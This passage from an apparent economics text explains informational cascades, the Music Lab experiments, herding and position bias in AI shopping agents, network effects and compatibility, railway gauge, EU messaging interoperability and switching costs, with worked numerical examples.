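If the first two buyers both bought the product, the third should buy it even if her own hint is bad, because two purchases are stronger evidence than one hint. Her decision then reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth buyer and everyone after him are in the same position she was. This is an informational cascade, a situation in which a buyer's action doesn't depend on their private information. If neither of the first two bought, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way, and nobody buys the product even if it is good.

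If the first two buyers choose differently, their decisions cancel out and the third buyer is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten buyers is about 1 in 1,800. The market therefore ends in the wrong cascade with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%, however many people follow.

A buyer who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if the 101st buyer could see the hints of all 100 predecessors and followed the majority of those and her own, she would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In a cascade, nearly all of that information goes unused. The market errs less often as hints improve, ending up wrong 37% of the time if hints are 60% accurate, 19% if they are 75% accurate and 6% if they are 90% accurate.

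A slightly better-informed first buyer can make a wrong cascade more likely. If her hint is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second buyer will always defer to her instead of tossing a coin, and so will the rest. The whole market then relies on one person's hint, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 2/7 to almost 1/3. This gives sellers good reason to court well-known early customers.

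### What breaks a cascade

The followers in a cascade add no evidence, because they would have bought regardless of their own hints. The odds that the product is good are 5 to 2 after two purchases and still 5 to 2 after a million more. A buyer with a bad hint lowers her own estimate to 5 to 4 and buys anyway. If a magazine whose reviews are also right two times in three then prints a bad review, her estimate falls to 5 to 8, so she doesn't buy, and people start to act on their own hints again. A bad review from a reviewer who was right only 56% of the time would be enough.

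Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted the fragility of cascades with network effects, which grow stronger as more people join. A product that leads only because of a cascade may dominate its market without being locked in.

Repeated public information also makes the right outcome more likely. When private hints are 75% accurate and there is no public information, the market is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. If the public receives an average of one equally accurate report per thousand buyers, this rises to 86% by the thousandth buyer. With an average of ten reports, it rises to 98%.

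Buyers may also learn from the results of earlier purchases, which can lead them to abandon even a widely adopted product. Farmers in a New Mexico village began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of the 84 growers who used it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, because the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that reversed. But the farmers could equally have tried a promising seed and disliked it, with little imitation involved.

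Seeing how satisfied earlier buyers were only partly solves the problem, however. A long enough run of bad hints or results will end a mistaken trend if buyers can see every earlier one. But if they see only a sample, most of the reports will be about the popular product, and the feedback in Arthur and Lane's model can reinforce its lead.

Price changes can also restart learning. In the example, a buyer who has seen two purchases values the product at 5/6 if her own hint is good and at 5/9 if it is bad. If the seller responds by raising the price from 0.50 to 0.60, only buyers with good hints will buy, so purchases become informative again. The seller of a good product that the first two buyers rejected could win back buyers with good hints by cutting the price from 0.50 to 0.44. Cascades are therefore most dangerous where prices are fixed or zero.

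When tastes vary, a stranger's purchase is weaker evidence because the stranger may like different things. But people with strong tastes continue to choose for themselves, so their purchases still carry some information when others are only imitating. A choice among many options also reveals more than a choice between buying and not buying. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action if people can choose from a continuous range, because small differences in what they do reveal small differences in what they know.

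*Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* adds the option of inspecting a product before paying. In its model, other people's purchases affect whether a buyer inspects a product, but nobody buys a product they haven't inspected and liked. Popularity therefore can't keep a bad product selling for long, though a good one may fail because nobody inspects it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) survey thirty years of such theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and conclude that watching others can lead to anything from efficient learning to none at all.

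### Music Lab

Theories like these are hard to test on real markets because each market happens only once. If a song becomes a hit, its fans can always say it succeeded because it was the best. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with young Americans. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

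The researchers randomly put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group that saw only the names of bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads. The researchers measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads in the independent group.

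One experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. The other showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first. The table combines figures from Salganik and Watts with figures from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all.

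| | Random grid | Column, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor who saw counts played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Inequality without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality with counts, across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average gap in a song's share between two groups without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gap in a song's share between two worlds with counts | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

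With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so in the second experiment a song's share typically differed between two worlds by more than half the average. These differences came only from chance and copying, since the songs were the same and the researchers had assigned people at random. Appeal still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

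This is good evidence that imitation makes success more unequal and less predictable. It is slightly weaker evidence that the column had a stronger effect than the grid. The experiments ran one after the other and drew participants from different parts of the recruiting site, so 74% of those in the second were women, compared with 36% in the first. The rise in unpredictability from the first experiment to the second also fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

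No world tipped to a single song either. The songs were free, and people could download as many as they liked and hear each one before deciding. Krumme and colleagues argued that popularity influenced which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their simulation, in which each song had a fixed chance of being downloaded once played, closely matched the inequality and unpredictability of the experiment's worlds. They also found that visitors to the independent group favoured the songs at the top of the column, although its order was random, so some of what looks like copying was probably due to position.

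The claim that popularity had no effect after listening is less certain. Salganik and Watts repeated the column version with 2,930 participants, who were older and more international. Those who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, compared with 14% for those who did not. The counts may have led them to better songs or made the same songs seem better.

In this third experiment, participants who saw counts played an average of 7.2 songs each, about twice as many as before, and success seems to have been more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspected that the extra listening kept good songs from being overlooked. Differences in taste also changed the ranking. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had been in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older listeners.

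*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most successful, and let 12,207 people choose. Most songs gained or lost popularity in line with the false ranking, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that such a recovery can happen when some people resist the crowd and choose what is best, because each of their choices gives later people another reason to do the same.

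### Outside the music market

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a large field experiment on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments an extra positive vote, an extra negative vote or neither. Comments that started with a positive vote attracted more positive votes from later readers. Those that started with a negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds and ended up with about the same score as untouched comments.

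Only false praise therefore lasted. A single vote influenced readers even though they could judge each comment for themselves in a few seconds. But voting costs nothing, and people may take more care when they spend money.

Evidence on purchases is mostly observational, so it is hard to tell whether neighbours who buy the same product are copying one another or responding to the same advertisement or shelf display. According to *Measuring Contagion in the Diffusion of Consumer Packaged Goods* (2024), most marketing models of durable goods allow for imitation, but models of new packaged goods have usually ignored it, partly because such goods carry little risk. In a study that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 most often gave their neighbours' adoption as the reason for their own. But they were not imitating blindly, because they could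 also see how well their neighbours' corn was growing.

### AI agents as buyers

Some people now delegate shopping to AI agents, which could in principle compare every product and ignore what earlier buyers chose. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested three models from that year in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and promotional tags.

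All three models preferred products with higher ratings and more reviews. A product collects reviews as it sells, so this preference can turn a lead in sales into further sales. The models also favored products with an "Overall Pick" badge and penalized those with a "Sponsored" tag.

Position had a large effect on which product the agents chose. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds against an unchanged rival by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. If a shop lists its bestsellers at the top, this bias will add to their lead, regardless of how the agent interprets the sales figures.

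Each agent in that study chose separately, so no choice could influence a later one. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let earlier choices influence later ones in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, which repeated Music Lab with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, they ran one world of 1,440 agents that chose independently and 16 worlds of 720 agents that saw earlier recommendation counts. Half of those 16 worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

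The models herded more than people had. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the songs' shares differed from those in the independent world. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did, for all 13 models. The agents were also less able than people to correct a mistaken lead.

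Models differed widely. GPT-5 came close to the human result when popular songs came first, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. Models that reason before answering generally herded less, as did those that scored higher on a general capability index. If that pattern holds for newer models, the most capable shopping agents may imitate about as much as people do, or less.

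The comparison with humans is rough, because people heard the songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Each world also contained copies of a single model, though the researchers gave the agents different ages, backgrounds and favourite genres. Real shoppers will use agents from several companies, whose biases may partly cancel out. Sellers face a different risk when many shoppers use the same model, because an update could suddenly end a product's lead. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and market shares changed substantially.

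*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) disputes that language models herd in the way earlier experiments suggested. Those experiments told a model how many others had chosen each answer, and capable models recognised the set-up as a test of conformity. When the models had to infer one another's opinions from a round-table discussion, they herded much less, and sometimes not at all. This is a serious objection to using such experiments to study human society, but it matters less for shopping, because online shops do display ratings and review counts as plain numbers.

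### When imitation is enough

Imitation alone can make positive feedback dominate a market if buyers can't judge quality beforehand, can see what others chose, and can't see how those choices turned out. A company hiring a management consultancy comes close to meeting these conditions. It can find out who the consultancy's clients are, but clients seldom publish disappointing results, and none of them knows what a rival would have achieved. Toothpaste buyers are far from meeting the conditions, since they can try a tube and switch next month. Music Lab met only some of them. Visitors could see what others chose, but they could tell whether they liked a song after listening for a few minutes, and the best songs tended to do well.

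Even where all this holds, buyers must copy quite consistently for one product to dominate. Narduzzo and Warglien describe a model by Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski in which each buyer asks several earlier buyers, follows the majority with probability *α* and goes against it otherwise. If buyers ask three people and a product's share is *x*, the chance that most of the three own it is

*m(x)* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³,

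and the chance that the next buyer chooses it is

*p(x)* = *α·m(x)* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *m(x)*).

If the product's share rises one percentage point above half, *p(x)* rises by 1.5(2*α* − 1) points. The market tips if that rise is more than one point, which requires *α* to be greater than 5/6. If buyers follow the majority nine times in ten, the leader settles at about 85% of sales. If they follow it eight times in ten, the leader's advantage gradually disappears.

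## Compatibility and the exchange of data between users

An accountant whose clients all send her files from the same spreadsheet program has a good reason to buy that program, even if she thinks another one is better. She would be buying it to open their files, not to imitate them. Once she has the program, the people who exchange files with her have a slightly stronger reason to buy it too. This positive feedback disappears if the better program can open the clients' files and save its own in a form they can read.

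### Direct and indirect effects

The accountant benefits directly from other users because she exchanges data with them. Telephones, fax machines and messaging apps have direct network effects too. Other network effects are indirect. A product's users attract suppliers of software, accessories or repairs, which benefit the next buyer. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of foreign cars, which sold slowly at first because buyers knew that few garages had experience with them.

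Indirect effects depend on what suppliers decide. Suppose a game costs $100,000 to write for one console and earns $10 a copy, and 2% of a console's owners will buy it. The developer must sell 10,000 copies to break even, so it will write the game only for a console with at least 500,000 owners. It would write the game for a console with 600,000 owners but not for one with 400,000. But if the developer can adapt the finished game to the smaller console for $20,000, it needs only 100,000 owners there, so it will release the game on both.

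Direct effects depend on who the other users are, since a telephone owner gains little when a stranger they will never call gets a telephone. Strangers contribute as much as friends to indirect effects because their spending also attracts suppliers. These indirect gains tend to shrink as the selection grows, and a console owner with 2,000 games to choose from gains little from another hundred.

When products are compatible or their users can exchange data, a product's effective user base can be much larger than the number of people who own it. Katz and Shapiro contrasted stereo record players, which could all play the same records, with quadraphonic ones, which needed records made for their own technology. Buyers of a popular brand of stereo player therefore had no more records to choose from than buyers of other brands.

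### Which firms want compatibility

Katz and Shapiro built a model to find out when firms will make their products work together. A buyer will pay up to *t* + *v(y)* for a product, where *t* is what it would be worth to that buyer if nobody else had it, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and *v(y)* is the value of that network. Buyers form their expectations first. The firms, whose products are otherwise identical, then decide how many units to sell, and prices adjust until all those units sell. In equilibrium, the buyers' expectations are correct.

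Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms have no cost per unit and that *v(y)* = 5√*y*. The keenest buyer has a *t* of 12, and the values of the others fall steadily from there, by 1 for each further buyer. If the firms sell *z* units in total, a firm with an expected network of *y* can charge

*p* = 12 + 5√*y* − *z*.

Each extra unit lowers the price by 1, so a firm earns most when the number of units it sells equals its price. If buyers expect the first firm to have 16 users and the second to have none, the first sells 16 units at a price of 12 + 20 − 16 = 16. The second could charge only 12 − 16 = −4, so it sells nothing, as buyers expected. Buyers would also have been right if they had all expected the second firm to win, the two firms to sell 9 units each, or a split of about 15 to 1. A firm can therefore dominate solely because buyers expect it to. Katz and Shapiro suggested that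 IBM's reputation as a market leader might explain its rapid rise in personal computers.

If the products are compatible, both firms offer the same network, and only one equilibrium remains.

| | Incompatible, one firm has every buyer | Incompatible, equal sales | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 16 and 0 | 9 each | 12.2 each |
| Profits | 256 and 0 | 81 each | 150 each |
| Buyers' gain, after paying | 128 | 162 | 300 |
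| Total gain | 384 | 324 | 600 |

A firm that holds the whole market loses 106 if the products become compatible, while its excluded rival gains 150. Two equal firms would both gain. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to seek it.

The excluded firm could try to pay the leader to cooperate. Compatibility would raise the total gain by 216, but most of that would go to buyers. The two firms' joint profits would rise by only 44, so they won't agree to compatibility if it costs 100.

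The leader's resistance matters less if its rival can build an adapter, because an adapter, unlike a common standard, doesn't need both firms' consent. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. In the example, the excluded firm would spend up to 150 on an adapter. Katz and Shapiro showed that a small firm may spend more than an adapter is worth to society, because part of its gain comes at the leader's expense. They noted that patent and copyright law affects whether a leader can block adapters.

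Leaders don't always resist compatibility. In *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter*, Economides (1995) showed that the sole owner of a technology may invite competitors to enter the market and license the technology to them for free if the network effect is strong enough. Buyers expect a monopolist to keep its price high and its network small, so they pay less for its product. Competition gives them reason to expect a large network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, too, a monopolist can sometimes earn more after a rival enters.

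### Moving too late or too soon

People who exchange data may also find it hard to leave an old standard. Suppose two firms share an old system. Each would gain 3 if both moved to a new one, but a firm that moved alone would lose 4. If each knew the other's views, either could safely go first, because the other would then gain by following. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other would follow, going first has an expected payoff of

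0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5.

Both firms stay with the old system, and each misses a gain of 3. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this problem excess inertia in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Talking solves it if both firms want to move. If they disagree, talking can make inertia worse, because a reluctant firm can announce its opposition and discourage an eager one from moving first.

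In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner showed that users can also adopt a new technology too soon. Suppose 100 people own an old machine and 60 newcomers are choosing between it and an incompatible new one. Each newcomer gains 2 by choosing the new machine. Each existing owner then loses 1.5, because the old machine stops gaining users and software makers abandon it. In total, the newcomers gain 120 and the owners lose 150, but the newcomers have no reason to take that loss into account. A seller can encourage early adoption by announcing a new product in advance, so that some buyers wait for it instead of adding to the old one's users.

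An installed base therefore doesn't always protect an old product. It discourages people who already depend on one another from switching, but newcomers who mostly deal with other newcomers can ignore it.

### How much compatibility prevents tipping

Compatibility is often partial. A converter may preserve a document's text but lose its layout, or a messaging app may pass on text but not calls. Let *c* be the fraction of the network benefit that crosses from one product to the other. If product A has a share *x* of users, A's following is worth *b*(*x* + *c*(1 − *x*)) to a buyer, and B's is worth *b*(1 − *x* + *cx*). The difference is

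*b*(1 − *c*)(2*x* − 1).

Without compatibility, the difference in network benefit between a product with market share *x* and its rival is *b*(2*x* − 1). Partial compatibility *c* has the same effect on competition as reducing *b* to *b*(1 − *c*). In the smooth model of varied tastes, a market tips only if the strength of the feedback exceeds 2*σ*. Tipping therefore stops once *c* exceeds one third if *b/σ* is 3, or two thirds if *b/σ* is 6.

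| Share of the benefit that crosses (*c*) | Leader's final share if *b/σ* = 3 | Leader's final share if *b/σ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 30% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |

A little compatibility has almost no effect on a very dominant product. Raising compatibility from 0 to 30% lowers the leader's figure by 24 percentage points in the middle column but by less than 2 in the last.

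When products are compatible, users still benefit as more people adopt them, but the feedback favours the shared standard instead of a single product. Suppose three word processors have 40%, 30% and 30% of users, and the two smaller ones share a file format. A new buyer can exchange files with 60% of users by choosing either of the smaller programs, but with only 40% by choosing the most popular one. The shared format may take over the market while the two programs that use it keep competing. Similarly, IBM lost much of the personal computer market to makers of clones, even as the design it shared with them displaced most others.

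Farrell and Saloner pointed out in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992) that an imperfect converter can leave users as a whole worse off. Some people who would otherwise have joined the majority buy the less popular product because a converter is available, and everyone they deal with must then put up with imperfect conversion.

One-way compatibility affects the contest more than two-way compatibility. If B's users can benefit from A's network but A's users get nothing from B's, the network benefit is *bx* for a buyer of A and *b*(1 − *x* + *cx*) for a buyer of B. With *b/σ* at 3, a dominant A collapses once *c* exceeds about 18%, compared with 33% under two-way compatibility. If *c* is 1, a buyer of B can reach everyone, and A ends up with about 6% of sales however large it was at the start. A leader therefore has good reason to change its file format often,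 sue the makers of adapters or cut its price, though the model doesn't include these responses.

Multi-homing can replace compatibility. If 40% of each messaging app's users also have the other app, a person with only one app can reach all of its users and 40% of the other's, the same effect as setting *c* to 40%. But if all the small app's users keep the big one and none of the big app's other users add the small one, someone with only the big app can reach everyone, while someone with only the small app can reach only that app's users. This kind of multi-homing adds to the leader's advantage, although it may also help the small app survive.

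Most people want to reach particular contacts, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a buyer cares equally about all users. For example, a city of 100,000 people might all use app A while a town of 1,000 all use app B. If nine in ten of a townsperson's contacts live in the town, B reaches 90% of them and A only 10%, even though A has 99% of all users. The townspeople will probably keep using B. Direct network effects can therefore produce several local monopolies instead of one global one, and a product's overall market share may be a poor guide to how dominant it is in a particular group.

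### Spreadsheets and the price of compatibility

In the late 1980s, Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet program for personal computers, and some, but not all, rival programs could read and write its files. Neil Gandal used this difference to test for network effects in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets* (1994). A hedonic study compares the prices of products with different features to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. Using prices from 1986 to 1991, Gandal found that Lotus compatibility and the ability to exchange data with external databases each added a significant premium to a program's price.

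In *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (1996), Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Kemerer studied software prices from 1987 to 1992. They measured a product's own installed base separately from its use of the Lotus menu system. A 1% larger installed base was associated with a 0.75% higher price, and programs with the Lotus menus cost 46% more on average.

A product's own following added to its price, which suggests that compatibility with Lotus was only partial, because full compatibility would have given buyers the whole network benefit regardless of that following. But popular programs may also have been better in ways that the researchers didn't measure, and buyers may have taken popularity as a sign of quality. The 46% premium doesn't measure the value of data exchange alone either, because familiar menus also save users from learning new commands. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer cautioned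 that their exact estimates changed with the sample and the form of the equation.

Gandal's result on files is therefore the more direct evidence that buyers will pay to exchange data. Neither study shows that this demand tipped the market. Microsoft Excel, which could open Lotus files, overtook Lotus 1-2-3 in the 1990s, as would be expected if compatibility weakens a leader's advantage. But Excel also benefited from the spread of Windows, so compatibility alone doesn't explain its success.

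### Railway gauge

Railway companies exchange wagons much as computer users exchange files, but a wagon can cross from one company's track to another's only if the rails are the same distance apart. The most common distance, or gauge, is 4 feet 8½ inches, which comes from coal tramways near Newcastle in England. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with it there and used it again for the first modern railways. According to the economic historian Puffert, most engineers have preferred a wider gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

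Two kinds of compatibility keep a railway's track gauge from changing. Within a railway, new wheels must fit the old track and new track the old wheels, so a railway that replaces worn-out equipment piece by piece never has a good moment to change gauge. Between railways, a new line gains most by matching the lines it connects with. Only the gauges of neighbouring lines matter directly, as in the example of the city and the town, so different regions could settle on different gauges and keep them.

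Railways in much of the southern United States used a gauge of 5 feet. Where their lines met those of the north, railways had to move freight from one wagon to another, change the wheels or use special wagons that could run on both gauges. These methods worked like imperfect converters. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, after months of preparation, southern railways moved one rail inwards by 3 inches on about 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than Stephenson's, close enough for the same wagons to use both.

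No railway would have wanted to change its gauge alone, since that would have cut it off from its southern neighbours. The companies already belonged to a cartel that set freight rates, and they could use it to agree on a date. Daniel Gross's *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020) uses route-level freight records to compare railways with steamships, which had no gauge, on the same routes. After the conversion, a large share of the traffic moved from ships to trains, but total shipments and prices hardly changed.

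The shift in traffic is strong evidence that compatibility was valuable, because the conversion happened almost overnight and steamships provide a natural comparison. Prices did not change, which suggests that the cartel kept much of the gain for its members. The episode also shows that an industry with a large installed base can still switch standards if its members can coordinate and the cost per mile is low enough.

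### The case against "network externalities"

In economics, an externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it has no reason to take into account. Economists usually treat externalities as a sign that a market is working badly. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that most of the effects called network externalities are not externalities.

One of Liebowitz and Margolis's arguments was about indirect effects, which reach buyers through prices. When more people buy computers, for example, chips may become cheaper, which benefits every other computer buyer. Economists had debated the reverse case early in the twentieth century, when Arthur Pigou treated the higher prices that extra demand causes as a cost to society. In Liebowitz and Margolis's example, someone who buys another pair of shoes may raise the price of leather, but leather suppliers gain what other shoe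 buyers lose, so nothing is wasted. They argued that cheaper chips likewise call for no remedy if the chip market works well, and that if it doesn't, a subsidy for computers would address the wrong problem.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a network's owner can take direct effects into account. Suppose a new subscriber to a telephone network is worth one cent a month to each of its 1,000 existing subscribers. The owner can offer the newcomer a discount of up to $10 a month and recover the money by charging the others slightly more. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that such network effects exist, but denied that they must lead to market failure.

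They were right that a network effect alone doesn't prove waste, but their argument about prices doesn't remove the feedback. If a popular computer has cheaper software than its rival, the next buyer still has a reason to choose it, however economists classify the effect. The argument also fits software less well than leather. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so developers must charge more than that to recover their costs, and some useful programs are never written because too few people own the machine that would run them.

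Ownership helps only partly, because the owner of one network has no reason to care about the users of another. In the earlier numerical example, the dominant firm prefers a market with a total gain of 384 to one with 600, because its own profit is higher in the first. Some standards also have no single owner. The southern railways needed a cartel to act as a single owner would, and little of the benefit reached their customers as lower prices.

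### Opening WhatsApp to other apps

The European Union has tried to increase compatibility by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that request it. So far, this requirement applies only to Meta's WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It took effect for WhatsApp in March 2024, starting with messages between two people. Voice and video calls must follow by September 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

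Two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. According to Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025), WhatsApp users who turn the feature on can exchange text, images, voice messages, videos and files with people on these apps. The other app must match WhatsApp's level of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message.

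In *An Update on How We're Building Safe and Secure Third-Party Chats* (2024), Meta said it planned to add group chats in 2025. It later said they would have to wait until its partners were ready, and they arrived only in December 2026. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reported that Balsio (formerly BirdyChat) was the only app that supported them. No major rival had connected to WhatsApp.

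The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) lists the new apps among the law's early benefits. The consumer group BEUC also counts messaging between apps as a gain, but complains that large technology companies too often get around the rules. Two new apps show that connecting is possible, but not that WhatsApp's lead has weakened, and the Commission considers it too early to judge the effect.

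In the model, the effect might be small because an opt-in can keep *c* low even if the technical connection works perfectly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenth of WhatsApp's users turn the feature on, and messaging without calls is worth 80% as much as the full service. Someone who has only Balsio then gets 8% of the benefit of WhatsApp's network.

The small number of rivals that have connected is more surprising, since Katz and Shapiro expected small firms to seek compatibility. Several existing services told the Commission they were interested but have not gone ahead. In the model, compatibility brings an immediate gain for a fixed cost. In practice, a messaging company must meet Meta's technical conditions and may attract few new users until more WhatsApp users opt in. Its current users can also install WhatsApp for free, which makes a connection less valuable to them.

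Email is an example of fuller compatibility. Anyone with an address can write to anyone else who has one, even if different companies provide their accounts, and neither person has to turn anything on. The Commission decided not to apply the Act's messaging duty to Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because they already use open standards.

The Commission also considered extending the duty to social networks. A contractor it hired found that connecting them was technically feasible, though harder than connecting messaging services. In a survey across all 27 member states, consumers were more interested in adding outside services, such as content moderation, to a network than in contacting people on another one. The Commission decided in April 2026 that an extension would be premature.

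In a separate antitrust case, the EU ordered Meta in June 2026 to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp while the EU investigates, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Access could help those chatbots compete with Meta's own, but it wouldn't let WhatsApp users message people on other apps. If anything, a wider choice of chatbots would give people another reason to use WhatsApp.

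## Costs that buyers bear to adopt and to switch

Once an airline has trained its pilots and mechanics for its first Airbus, they only need to update their skills when Airbus brings out a new version, so the airline has a reason to buy from Airbus again. Arthur called this "customer groove-in" and thought it was one of the main causes of increasing returns in high technology. Stanford News reported his similar example of Air India, which learns more about flying Boeing aircraft, maintaining them and ordering parts the more it uses them. Breakfast cereal buyers need no such learning, so cereal makers try to win loyalty through advertising, which adds less and less profit as they spend more.

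Arthur concluded that the more of a market a company captures, the easier it becomes to capture future markets. Training explains why Airbus keeps an existing customer, but a company must also win new customers to increase its lead. Training doesn't explain why an airline that has never owned an Airbus would choose one.

### What a buyer would have to pay again

Only part of an adoption cost is also a switching cost. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for an airline that buys ten aircraft and replaces them when they wear out.

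| | First purchase | Replacement from the same maker | Replacement from another maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Training of pilots and mechanics | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Spare parts, tools and simulators | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| New procedures, schedules and records | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 560 | 508 | 553 |

The switching cost is 553 − 508 = 45, so a rival must offer aircraft that are about 9% cheaper, or better by the same amount, to win the airline. The aircraft are by far the largest part of the adoption cost but add nothing to the switching cost, because the airline has to buy new ones anyway. They would add to it if the airline changed makers while its old aircraft still had years of use left and would sell for little.

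The airline cannot recover the 60 it first spent on training, equipment and reorganisation, whichever maker it chooses next. It stays with the same maker to avoid spending most of that again. A large airline that already flies both makes has paid for both sets of skills and parts, so it can move its next order at little cost. For a small airline, a mixed fleet may be too expensive. High adoption costs therefore discourage multi-homing, which might otherwise keep a market open.

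Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs and network effects both come from buyers' wish for compatibility. Network effects arise when buyers want a product that works with other people's, while switching costs arise when they want one that works with their own earlier purchases, which a first-time buyer doesn't have.

### Why a costly choice favours a proven product

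A high adoption cost can still draw new buyers to the leading product, because a buyer whose first choice fails must pay that cost again for the other product. Suppose the well-known leader has a 90% chance of suiting a new buyer, and a rival with few users has an 80% chance. Choosing the rival then adds 10% of the adoption cost to the buyer's expected costs. If the adoption cost is 60, this adds 6, so the buyer will choose the leader even if the rival's price is 2 lower. If the adoption cost is 1, it adds only 0.1, and the same price difference is enough for the buyer to choose the rival.

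This gives a cautious buyer a stronger reason to copy others, or to wait until somebody else has tried the rival. But the leader's advantage from having more customers is limited. Once a few dozen respected customers have used the rival for several years, a new buyer may think it as likely to suit them as the leader's product, even if the leader has a hundred times as many customers.

### Low prices first, high prices later

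Once customers have paid to adopt a product, its seller can charge them more. Suppose two firms sell identical products that cost 10 to make, each buyer buys once this year and once next year, and changing supplier costs the buyer 6. Next year, a rival can't profitably charge less than 10, so a firm can charge its own customers up to 16 and earn 6 from each. Both firms know this, so they compete for each new customer until this year's price falls to 4. The buyer pays 4 + 16 = 20 over the two years, the same as without a switching cost.

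In this simple case, switching costs change only the timing of payments. Paul Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, analysed two firms that sell different products and whose customers can switch in the second period at a cost. Prices are again lower in the first period, when the firms compete for customers who will be valuable later. But far-sighted buyers know that a firm with a large share will charge more in the second period, so a price cut attracts fewer of them. The firms then have less reason to cut prices, which may be higher in both periods than without switching costs.

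Farrell and Klemperer use the term "bargain-then-ripoff" for pricing that starts low to attract customers and rises once switching is costly. Even if the low price offsets the high one, customers may buy too much while the product is cheap and too little afterwards. The seller also recovers the early discount only if customers stay. Arthur noted that America Online had built a lead of more than 4.5 million subscribers by giving away services, but he doubted that it could profit from them now that the open internet offered an alternative.

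### The disadvantage of having captive customers

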